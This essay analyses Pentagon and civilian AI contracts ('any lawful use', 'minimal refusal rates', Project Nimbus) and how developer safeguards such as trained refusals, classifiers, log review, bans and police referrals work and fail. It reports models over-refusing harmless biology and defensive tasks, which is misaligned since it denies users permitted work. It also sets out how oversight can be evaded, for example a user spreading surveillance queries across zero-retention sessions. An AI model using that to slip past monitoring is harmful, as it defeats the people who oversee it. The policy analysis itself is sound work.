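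Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told the outlet that the contracts cast doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on the military. She pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic kept defending their red lines long after they had signed contracts to work on "autonomous systems". That phrase also covers supply drones and software that patches computers, so signing such a contract doesn't by itself contradict a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Because of the redactions, it is impossible to tell which systems the parties meant.

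It is also unclear how firmly the 2025 agreements restricted the Pentagon. According to Tillipman, Anthropic says mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons were never among the uses in its Pentagon contracts. Senator Elizabeth Warren goes further in a letter to Hegseth, describing "previously agreed to contractual limitations" on both (Warren, 2026). The difference matters because a use missing from a list of planned work is easier to add later than one the contract forbids.

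Hegseth set out to remove such limits on January 9, 2026, when he signed a memorandum on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon.) He wrote that the military must use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services.

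The order bound only officials. Companies would have to accept the new language only if they signed a contract containing it. But the order applied to every AI contract, so a developer couldn't avoid the language by selling to a different part of the department. Hegseth also created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The board could therefore weaken a contract whose limits depend on the Pentagon's own policies, unless the contract specifies those policies as they stood on a particular date.

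### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks on February 27, 2026, after a few days of negotiation, and published parts of it the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract starts by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", and most of the limits that follow depend on rules outside the contract.

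The clause on weapons prohibits the Pentagon from letting the model direct autonomous weapons on its own, but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Warren notes that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. If it decided that approving a mission in advance was enough for a particular weapon, the clause might not require anything more. OpenAI's better argument is that it supplies the model only through the cloud, and it thinks a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board.

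The February text prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. It did not prohibit monitoring under some constraint, and the Pentagon could have argued that records on sale to anyone were not private.

On March 2, OpenAI announced an amendment that explicitly addresses purchased records. It says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and that the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data it has bought. The amendment is stricter than the February wording in two ways. It covers the surveillance of a single person, while OpenAI's red line concerns only mass surveillance. It also records the Pentagon's own understanding of the limit, which the Pentagon's lawyers would find awkward to disown later.

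One of two weaknesses Tillipman sees in the amendment is its introductory phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", which is followed by a list that includes the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The phrase could merely reinforce the ban by noting that the law requires it too, or it could make the ban conditional, so that surveillance the law permits is not a breach. Tillipman leans towards the second reading because the rest of the published text also defines its limits by reference to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets. She thinks the government accepted this structure because it removed the risk of a supplier switching off the model during an operation.

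The other weakness is the word "intentionally". A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) that it was "the get out of jail free card right there". If the contract doesn't define domestic surveillance, the parties can disagree about whether the ban covers information on Americans that turns up during other work.

The amendment would probably forbid the protest search, because the Pentagon would be deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data. Suppose instead that an analyst has the same records for 50,000 phones and asks the model to find one foreign agent among them. The model analyzes everyone's movements and returns the agent along with 200 people who regularly met him, most of them American. The Pentagon could say that it intended to find only the agent. The contract would restrict this search only if its definition of "domestic surveillance"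 covered such incidental results, or if it required the analyst to report and delete them. Tillipman suggests either a definition that covers foreseeable incidental results or a procedure for handling them.

OpenAI also said that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. That limit would exclude many of the most worrying uses, but it isn't in the contract language that OpenAI quoted. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he didn't believe the provision was in the contract, partly because it would keep the model out of urgent intelligence work on Iran. Carson isn't neutral, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but OpenAI could answer him by publishing the clause.

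### How OpenAI defends the wording

OpenAI argues that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It says the Pentagon made clear in the talks that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, and that the contract now states this explicitly. OpenAI keeps control of its safety stack, the technical controls around the model, and its engineers with security clearances will be "in the loop". It also asked the government to offer all developers the same terms.

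OpenAI says the government could not loosen the contract's limits by changing the law, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today". If Congress weakened FISA next year, the Pentagon would still have to use OpenAI's models under the older, stricter version.

That would be an advantage over a plain any-lawful-use clause. But the text OpenAI has published gives a version date only for Directive 3000.09 (January 25, 2023). The surveillance clause refers to "applicable DoD directives" and the weapons clause to "Department policy", both without dates. Another part of the contract may set the versions of all of them. Tillipman notes that the public can't judge how the freeze works without the full agreement. A freeze would also preserve only the text of a law. If government lawyers decided next year that the existing FISA allowed a kind of search they had previously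 thought illegal, OpenAI would still be relying on the government's interpretation.

OpenAI presents its engineers as a safeguard, but records that The Intercept obtained describe a slightly different role. Under the amended agreement of February 27, the engineers help government staff set up and use the system, and the Pentagon may send them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. They could notice misuse while doing that work, but they would be reporting on colleagues whose mission they were there to support. The amendment's "System Oversight" section may explain what they can do about misuse, but the government redacted all of it.

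### Google's terms and the May announcement

Google reached its own agreement for classified work in April 2026. A source confirmed to Axios that it allowed "all lawful use" (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). The Information reported more detailed terms, but Reuters could not verify the report. The Reuters story, as carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE, quotes the parties as agreeing that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

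This wording is weaker than OpenAI's. Contract lawyers normally write "shall not" for a duty, and "should not" can express only a hope. The condition about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, which would make mass surveillance acceptable if it had an appropriate human overseer. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google told the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*) that it was proud to support national security along with other leading companies, and gave examples such as logistics, translation and cybersecurity.

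The table compares these terms with what Anthropic asked for and the Pentagon refused.

| | Anthropic's proposal | OpenAI's agreement, as amended | Google's agreement, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | The system "should not" serve mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
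| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | None where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | The same "should not", with the same condition |
| Who interprets the limit | Anthropic | Mostly the Pentagon | The Pentagon |
| Safety settings | Not public | OpenAI says it has full discretion | Google helps adjust them at the government's request |

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. Reports differ on whether seven or eight companies took part because the number changed during the day. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the morning press release named seven: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. A few hours later, Michael's office announced on X that Oracle had joined. The press release now online, the Department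 of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists all eight.

"Signed" may also be too strong a word, because a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already under contract and others were still finalising details. The eight sell different things. Nvidia mainly makes chips, Amazon and Oracle run data centres, and Reflection had not yet released a model to the public.

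The press release describes the purpose as "lawful operational use". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to Google's "any lawful purpose". How similar is unknown. The comparison between Google and OpenAI suggests that two contracts can both allow all lawful uses and still differ on who controls the filters. In July, Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of the eight agreements. She also asked whether their terms were identical and whether he had offered any of the companies narrower language than he offered Anthropic. She complained that the Pentagon had told Congress only that the contracts allowed lawful use.

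According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), two senators proposed a bill in October that would make large AI contractors report security incidents and worrying model behaviour to the Pentagon. These reports would help the Pentagon monitor its suppliers, but they wouldn't help the public or the suppliers monitor the Pentagon.

Michael defended having eight suppliers by saying that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Using several suppliers is sensible, since any one of them might fail or raise its prices, but it also gives each supplier less leverage to ask for limits. Officials reportedly hoped that the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its conditions, but Anthropic kept them. Its litigation with the government was still going on in October, when former officials asked an appeals court to reconsider a ruling, as Vincent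 (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

A contract can also specify how the model behaves, which may matter more than what the customer promises, because if the model refuses a request, the parties don't have to argue afterwards about what the contract meant.

In September 2026, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* described a version of OpenAI's contract, labelled "P00003", that the Pentagon had released in response to the outlet's lawsuit. This version listed "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables and defined them as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI appeared to have accepted the contents of an expanded P00003 in a separate document that both sides signed on February 6, 2026.

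OpenAI denied agreeing to this. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said that the document seemed to be an early draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the Pentagon had removed it before the parties signed.

The government's account changed several times. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers were marked as drafts. When it asked which version it had received, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an official in Michael's department, suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing", promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer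 wrote that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but did not say when. Another Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase did not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

Both sides' statements support one conclusion, that the Pentagon asked for the language. Whether OpenAI ever signed it is unsettled. Evans's denial covers every version of the contract, while Bliss's covers only those now in force. If OpenAI had accepted the phrase on February 6 and the parties had dropped it on February 27, Bliss would be right and Evans wrong. The February 27 version still has a heading about testing and refining the mission models, but the government blacked out the text below it. An unredacted copy of that passage and the final version of P00003 would resolve the question. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but that has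 no bearing on what the Pentagon's lawyer wrote.)

The phrase is also ambiguous. Khlaaf thinks it probably means "little or no safeguards". A more innocent reading is that the Pentagon wanted fewer mistaken refusals. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to rank targets for a drone strike, so it would be useless to an air force that needed to rank a lawful list of targets. Suppose a model refuses 10% of an analyst's requests, and nine in ten of those refusals are mistakes. A developer could cut the refusal rate to 1% by fixing only the mistakes, or by removing most of the mistaken refusals and most of the justified ones. A contract that sets only a rate allows either approach, and Hegseth's memo gives some reason to think the Pentagon wouldn't want to rule out the second.

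OpenAI said publicly on February 28 that it was not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models. A contract that promised minimal refusals would have been hard to reconcile with that statement, so OpenAI had a reason to get the phrase removed, if it was ever there. Tillipman had already asked what happens when OpenAI's safety stack blocks a use that the contract permits because it allows all lawful purposes. The published text doesn't settle whether the block or the permission would prevail.

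### What a developer can do about a breach

Suppose a developer learns that a military unit has used its model for a search that the developer believes the contract prohibits. Under a standard federal contract, the developer usually has to keep providing the service while it pursues a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, which governs disputes between agencies and their suppliers. A decision may take months or years, and if the developer wins, it usually receives money.

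Money is a poor remedy when a customer breaks a limit on use. Unlike a contractor that isn't paid for building a bridge, a developer whose model helped the government follow protesters has lost little or nothing that a court could measure, and may even have earned a fee for the extra use. The protesters have been harmed, but they generally can't enforce a contract they didn't sign. They would have to sue under the Constitution or a surveillance law, which they could have done without any contract.

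The government also has powers that ordinary customers don't. It can end a standard contract for its own convenience, without accusing the supplier of anything, and it can order changes to the work.

Tillipman explains that the Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply to other transaction agreements, which fall outside the standard procurement rules. The parties may copy the Act's procedures, invent their own or have none, so a developer can end up with better protection than usual or with no protection. A developer with enough bargaining power could negotiate the right to suspend one disputed function while a judge with a security clearance decided the dispute within, say, ten days. This would partly answer the Pentagon's objection to vendors who interpret their own rules, because neither side would make the final decision. No published Pentagon agreement contains such a term.

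Anthropic's 2025 award was an other transaction agreement. OpenAI did not say what kind of instrument its February agreement was, which Tillipman considered a serious gap when she analysed it in March. The Intercept's documents partly fill that gap by presenting the February text as an update of the 2025 prototype deal, so it is probably an other transaction agreement too. If so, OpenAI's remedies are those set out in the unpublished pages.

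OpenAI says that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. The threat may deter some violations, since the military wouldn't want to lose a model it relied on. But termination would take the model away from people who schedule supply flights as well as from the unit that misused it, and it wouldn't undo the misuse. A developer would rarely give up a whole contract over one disputed use. In wartime, the government may also prevent the developer from leaving. The administration was reportedly prepared to use its legal powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

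### Project Nimbus

A customer can also require a supplier to give up the right to withdraw service. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. That year a lawyer at Israel's finance ministry told reporters that the terms would prevent the companies from shutting off services or denying them to particular government bodies.

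The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported more of the terms in October 2025, based on leaked finance ministry documents and people familiar with the negotiations. By their account, the deal bars the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if they conclude that it has broken their terms of service. If they did so, they would face financial penalties and legal action. Israel may use the services as it likes, provided that it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

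Google describes the contract differently, saying that the ministries that use Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the work isn't directed at sensitive military or intelligence tasks. The two accounts could both be accurate if the ministries accepted Google's rules in a contract that stops Google from enforcing them by cutting off service, the penalty that most developers rely on.

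The reported terms restrict the supplier more than an any-lawful-use clause, which widens what the customer may do but can leave the supplier free to end the contract. Microsoft was free to cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in September 2025. If the leaked terms are genuine, Amazon and Google could not have done the same without breaching their contract, so the unit's reported plan to move its data to Amazon would have protected the unit from a similar cutoff.

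### When an integrator holds the contract

The Pentagon used Claude in Iran through Palantir's Maven system, so at least two contracts governed that use: Palantir's contract with the Pentagon and its commercial agreement with Anthropic. Tillipman points out that in such cases the developer's own agreement with the government may not determine how soldiers use the model.

If Anthropic's agreement with an integrator bans mass surveillance but the integrator's contract with the Pentagon allows any lawful use, the integrator will have to break one of them when the Pentagon asks for a lawful mass search of Americans' records. It will probably keep its promise to the Pentagon, its paying customer. Anthropic could then make a claim against the integrator but not against the Pentagon, which promised Anthropic nothing in that contract. Anthropic could also stop supplying the integrator, but that would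 affect the integrator's other customers too.

Hegseth's order increases the pressure on integrators because it applies to any contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services, including theirs. An integrator that wants to avoid making incompatible promises has to persuade the developer to drop its restrictions or find another developer. The Pentagon can thus obtain any-lawful-use terms from a developer with which it never negotiates.

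Integrators also know less about the models they sell. On October 20, 2026, the Pentagon issued contract templates for a different purpose, to carry out a presidential order that federal agencies buy only "ideologically neutral" language models. In an attachment quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), officials accept that suppliers closer to the original developer can generally provide more information. The same is likely true of information about a model's safeguards.

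### The civilian clause

Civilian agencies nearly got an any-lawful-use clause as well. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's civilian purchasing, published a draft clause for AI contracts. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of each contract, to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose".

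The draft would have settled several questions that the Pentagon's published agreements leave open, nearly always in the government's favour. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of a supplier's "discretionary policies", which would include most usage policies. The clause would override any conflicting developer terms, and an integrator would be responsible for the developer's compliance. Suppliers would also have had to keep their staff from reading government data unless strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. That is a reasonable privacy rule, but it would also have made it harder for a developer to find out how an agency was using its model.

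GSA could not use the ban on refusals to make a developer retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer would presumably have had to switch off a separate filter that blocked lawful requests, but it could have argued that refusals the model had learned in training were allowed.

After strong objections from industry, GSA revised the clause in June to limit the licence to the purposes and scope of each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). For example, an agency that bought a model to answer questions about pensions could no longer rely on the clause to use it for investigating pensioners. In late September GSA issued the final text as a "class deviation", which changes its procurement rules before the formal process is complete. Contracting officers could use the text at once and had to use it from October 19. GSA still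 plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, but had set no dates when Will (2026) described the text in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

The final clause still overrides a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Limiting the licence to the contract's scope, as the June text does, would leave fewer conflicts to override. The government can also suspend its use of a model at any time and test it for "unsolicited ideological content". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the final clause much less harmful than the drafts, but told Will (2026), for *‘Hallelujah’*, that it still left "a little bit of room" for officials to coerce a supplier.

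Suppliers and civil liberties groups could oppose the any-lawful-use licence because GSA had published it and asked for comments twice. Many of the suppliers were protecting their intellectual property and profits rather than the people an agency might investigate, but the narrower licence helps both the suppliers and those people. Hegseth, by contrast, gave his order in a memo to his own staff, and the companies negotiated the resulting contracts in private, so outsiders had no draft to comment on. OpenAI's surveillance clause changed only after the company published some of the wording and its users objected.

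## How limits are enforced once a model is in use

A contract clause restrains a customer only if somebody notices a breach and complains. The safety stack, the developer's set of controls on how the model is used, can act sooner. If a Pentagon analyst asks a model to name everyone who attended a protest, the model may refuse, a separate filter may block the request, or a reviewer may find the request in the logs and close the account. These controls need different information, and some stop working when the model runs outside the developer's servers.

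### Refusals the model has learned

Developers train models to decline some requests. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions or planning that could help someone commit violence. It still wants the model to answer factual and historical questions about violence without giving operational detail. A trained refusal is part of the model's weights, so it works wherever the model runs. But the model can judge a request only by its text, and a novelist may send the same question as someone planning an attack.

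Developers publish few error rates for refusals, but outside tests give some idea of them. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening AI-assisted biological design, tested how often three Claude models declined to assess toxin sequences and harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 76% and 7%, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. The gap between Sonnet and Opus on toxins is small enough to be chance, but Sonnet declined far more of the harmless sequences, so its extra refusals added little or no safety. The task was also defensive, so even the refusals to assess toxins would have been unhelpful to a laboratory that wanted its orders checked for them.

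### Filters around the model

A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers for particular kinds of harm. A developer can update it without retraining the main model. When one of the biology classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detects a restricted task, Anthropic sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which has less knowledge of biology and so can't help a malicious user as much.

Running a large classifier on every request takes a lot of compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system that uses less. A simple test of the main model's internal signals runs on every exchange, and only those it flags as suspicious go to a more compute-intensive check, which evaluates the request and answer together.

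The developer also has to decide how cautious a classifier should be. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and it made this "safety margin" wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Independent testers noticed the effect in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model on about 8% of the tasks in one general index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Ordinary customers ask fewer such questions than testers do, but a biology teacher might well have found the model useless for work.

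Developers can measure how much live traffic a classifier blocks, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports this figure for the first week of use. The figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks. Live traffic isn't labelled, so it can't show how many harmful requests got through. To estimate that, the researchers had people attack the system and counted the serious weaknesses found per thousand queries. These measurements work better for dangers that show up in the text, such as weapons instructions, than for unlawful surveillance, which the text often doesn't reveal.

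Anthropic charges customers for requests that its classifiers for biology, distillation and frontier model development block before Claude answers. It says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards and that these classifiers made the fewest mistakes as of September 2026. Requests that other classifiers block before any answer are free. Charging only where mistakes are rarest is sensible, but it also gives the company less financial reason to correct the remaining mistakes.

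### From a flag to a ban

Some misuse can be detected only across several conversations, so OpenAI's automated systems examine users' behaviour as well as single messages. Trained staff read what the systems flag and decide whether a user has broken the rules, might commit violence or poses little risk. OpenAI says it needs people for this because automated systems may not fully capture intent.

Human review is also the stage most easily overwhelmed. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of ChatGPT messages. A company can use a classifier to check ten times as many messages by buying more computing power, but to expand human review it has to hire and train more people, which brings in no revenue.

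Detection is most reliable when a developer knows exactly what to look for. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material. About 84% came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Anthropic's classifier for new images produced 2,018 reports. There is no comparable database of known abusive searches for police surveillance or military targeting.

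After a violation, a developer can warn a user, suspend the account or close it. In one six-month period, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. If all those reversals corrected mistakes, at least about 0.4% of the bans were wrong. About 11% of appeals succeeded, and if the bans that nobody appealed were wrong just as often, the total would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably much lower because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, though some wrongly banned customers also switch to another provider instead of appealing.

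A developer can also fail to act on a warning from outside. In April 2026 a woman in California sued OpenAI, alleging that her former partner had used ChatGPT to produce harmful reports about her during months of stalking. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Sued for ChatGPT's Role in Stalking and Harassment* (2026), she alleges that the company did not restrict his access despite repeated warnings. If she is right, OpenAI had already been told about the danger, so better classifiers would not have been enough.

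### Which controls survive in each place

The table shows the usual position. A contract can change most of it.

| Where the model runs | Trained refusals | Classifiers | Logs and account review | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own cloud | Work | The developer runs and updates them | The developer, unless it has promised not to keep or read data | The developer, for each account |
| Another company's cloud | Work | The developer or the cloud company, as they agree | The cloud company; the developer sees what the two agree to share | The cloud company, for each account; the developer by withdrawing the model |
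| Classified cloud where the developer runs the model | Work | The developer | The agency and any developer staff with clearance and permission | The developer, if the contract allows it |
| Disconnected network that the customer runs | Work as delivered | Only those installed with the model; the customer controls updates | The customer | The customer |
| Released weights | Work until someone retrains the model | Only if the user installs them | The user, if anyone | Nobody |

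A developer loses some control even when its model runs on another company's commercial cloud. Amazon's Bedrock, for example, has no human review. Companies that only rent out chips see less than cloud providers do, and their bills don't show which people a customer asks a model about.

On a disconnected network, the developer may never learn about a breach. Its classifiers also become outdated unless the customer installs new versions, and a customer that finds the classifiers annoying has little reason to do so quickly.

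### Privacy removes the evidence

A law firm can't send its clients' documents to a supplier whose staff might read them, so developers offer business terms that limit what data they keep and who may see it. Under the strictest terms, usually called zero data retention, the developer doesn't store requests and answers after processing them. A classifier can still block a request as it passes through, but the developer can't later review it in context or investigate a complaint.

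Suppose a security company asks a model 20 questions a day about one journalist's travel. Any one of them could come from a travel agent. A month's 600 questions together would make the surveillance obvious, but a developer that stores nothing can only judge each question alone. Microsoft had a similar problem with the Israeli military because it had promised not to read its customers' content.

The privacy terms also protect people, because hackers can steal stored conversations and governments can demand them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for users' content in the first half of 2026, 620 for other records and 28 emergency requests. Dissidents and people named in a hospital's or a police force's files have good reason to prefer a developer with no stored conversations to hand over.

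Developers can keep some evidence without keeping everything. A developer could store only flagged exchanges for a short time, or count how often each account triggers a classifier and delete the text. Anthropic's 30-day retention for Mythos customers is another compromise. The customer could instead hold the logs and open them to an agreed auditor, but could then leave things out. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove facts about their work without revealing the data. This seems more promising for checking which model a customer ran than why the customer ran it.

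A developer could also refuse zero retention to customers that use its models for policing, surveillance or weapons. It would probably lose sales, because those customers value secrecy highly. Its willingness to accept that loss would be better evidence of its priorities than the wording of its usage policy.

### OpenAI's classified deployment

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its Pentagon agreement (cloud-only access, its own safety stack and cleared staff) let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon doesn't cross OpenAI's red lines, because OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers. It also says that other developers have reduced or removed their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies, but it doesn't name them or offer evidence.

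If OpenAI's description of its own safeguards is accurate, it has far more control than a developer that hands over a copy of its model. But "verify" overstates what the safeguards can do. A classifier could flag a request to compile a profile of a named American, but it couldn't detect whether an officer had properly reviewed a target before approving a strike, because the review happens outside the software. The cloud-only rule prevents the model from running on a drone, but a model in a data centre can still propose targets, as Claude reportedly did in the Iran campaign.

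Staff with security clearances could fill some of these gaps by asking how the military used an answer. OpenAI has not said how many there are, whether they can read every request or whom they may tell about problems. Secrecy rules would stop them from warning the public, and they could discuss the details only with colleagues with the right clearance. Outsiders therefore have to trust OpenAI's account of the safeguards, as well as the Pentagon's account of its own conduct.

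### When a filter blocks a use that the contract allows

OpenAI's published terms don't specify whether a block overrides the permission for all lawful purposes, but in practice the block takes effect first. If a classifier stops a planner from ranking a lawful list of targets, the Pentagon has to complain, negotiate or try another supplier. If OpenAI relied on a contractual ban alone, the military could go ahead and OpenAI would have to complain afterwards. This is why Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement.

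But she doubts that the Pentagon accepts this arrangement. She thinks Hegseth's order to use models free from usage policy constraints covers technical filters as well as contract terms. Altman told OpenAI's employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions," and using a filter to block a lawful operation comes close to making such a decision. The Pentagon can also press OpenAI to loosen the filter, and Google has reportedly already agreed to such adjustments.

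The military has a serious objection to such filters. A mistaken block that would only annoy a student could lead to deaths during a missile attack, and the Pentagon already fears that a supplier might shut down a model in the middle of an operation. One compromise would be to let a named officer override most blocks, provided that cleared staff on both sides later reviewed the record. OpenAI could exempt its red lines from the override. It would prevent less misuse this way, but it would have evidence of what happened. That seems reasonable for lawful, urgent uses, but only if the reviewers could act on what they found.

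### Models built to refuse less

Developers can also change the model itself for a government customer. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies, which it said refused less often when working with classified information. An analyst who needs a summary of a captured bomb-making manual has a legitimate reason to want fewer refusals. The Pentagon's request that OpenAI supply models with "minimal refusal rates" was much broader.

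A developer's public rules for its models may not apply to specialised versions. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which it uses in training to shape Claude's behaviour, covers its general-access models. Specialised models may share most of those values, but outsiders can't infer that from the constitution. OpenAI says it is unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work, but doesn't say which safeguards are key.

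Fewer refusals matter most on a disconnected network, where trained refusals may be the only control that doesn't depend on the customer's cooperation. If a model refuses less on OpenAI's own servers, classifiers and reviewers can still catch misuse, but on an agency's network the agency's rules may be the only other safeguard.

Developers could show what they changed in the government version of a model, without revealing secrets, by testing it and the public version on the same requests and publishing the refusal rates. One set of requests would cover lawful military tasks, and the other would cover uses the developers prohibit. If the government version refused fewer of the lawful tasks and just as many of the prohibited ones, critics would have much less to object to.

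### When to call the police

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had considered whether to refer it to the police. They did not find "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for referral at the time. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account.

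The safety systems had worked as designed up to the ban. But a ban does little to stop a dangerous person, who can open another account or use another company's model. The developer also can no longer see what that person is planning, unless its systems recognise the new account. If reviewers believe a threat may be real, banning the user and telling nobody can be worse than watching the account or reporting it.

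O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had relaxed its criteria for reporting accounts some months before her letter, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, means and time. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account. She did not say whether OpenAI had then reviewed earlier bans for violence, which would have been an obvious precaution but would have required the company to keep those conversations.

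After the shooting, OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. In October it said it would publish a safety report every six months, beginning in early 2027, and disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether the new criteria work better.

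A referral can lead to a conviction or weeks in detention. In March 2026 a Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. According to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, OpenAI alerted the FBI, and the man later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had claimed to own several guns, which his lawyer denied. In Brazil, police held a farmer for 54 days over messages about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. He denies guilt. According to Rijo, his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. A developer that reports a user should hand over both sides of the relevant exchange, because the replies may show whether the user was writing fiction or the chatbot encouraged him.

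Critics see dangers in reporting more people to the police. Futurism warned that someone could pose as an enemy and make threats in ChatGPT so that armed police would go to the enemy's home. It also relayed readers' concern that police with little training in calming people down would make some mental health crises worse.

The threshold for reporting is hard to set. Suppose a strict rule produces 200 reports, of which 20 concern people who would otherwise have attacked someone. A looser rule produces 2,000 reports, of which 40 concern such people. One in 50 of the looser rule's reports is therefore justified, but only one in 90 of the 1,800 additional reports is. Those additional reports might still be worthwhile if the police made a careful visit, but much less so if they broke down the door. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how the local police behave, so a company with users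 all over the world can't apply one rule everywhere with the same results.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). On December 3 a federal judge rejected a request to keep the conversations sealed in full.

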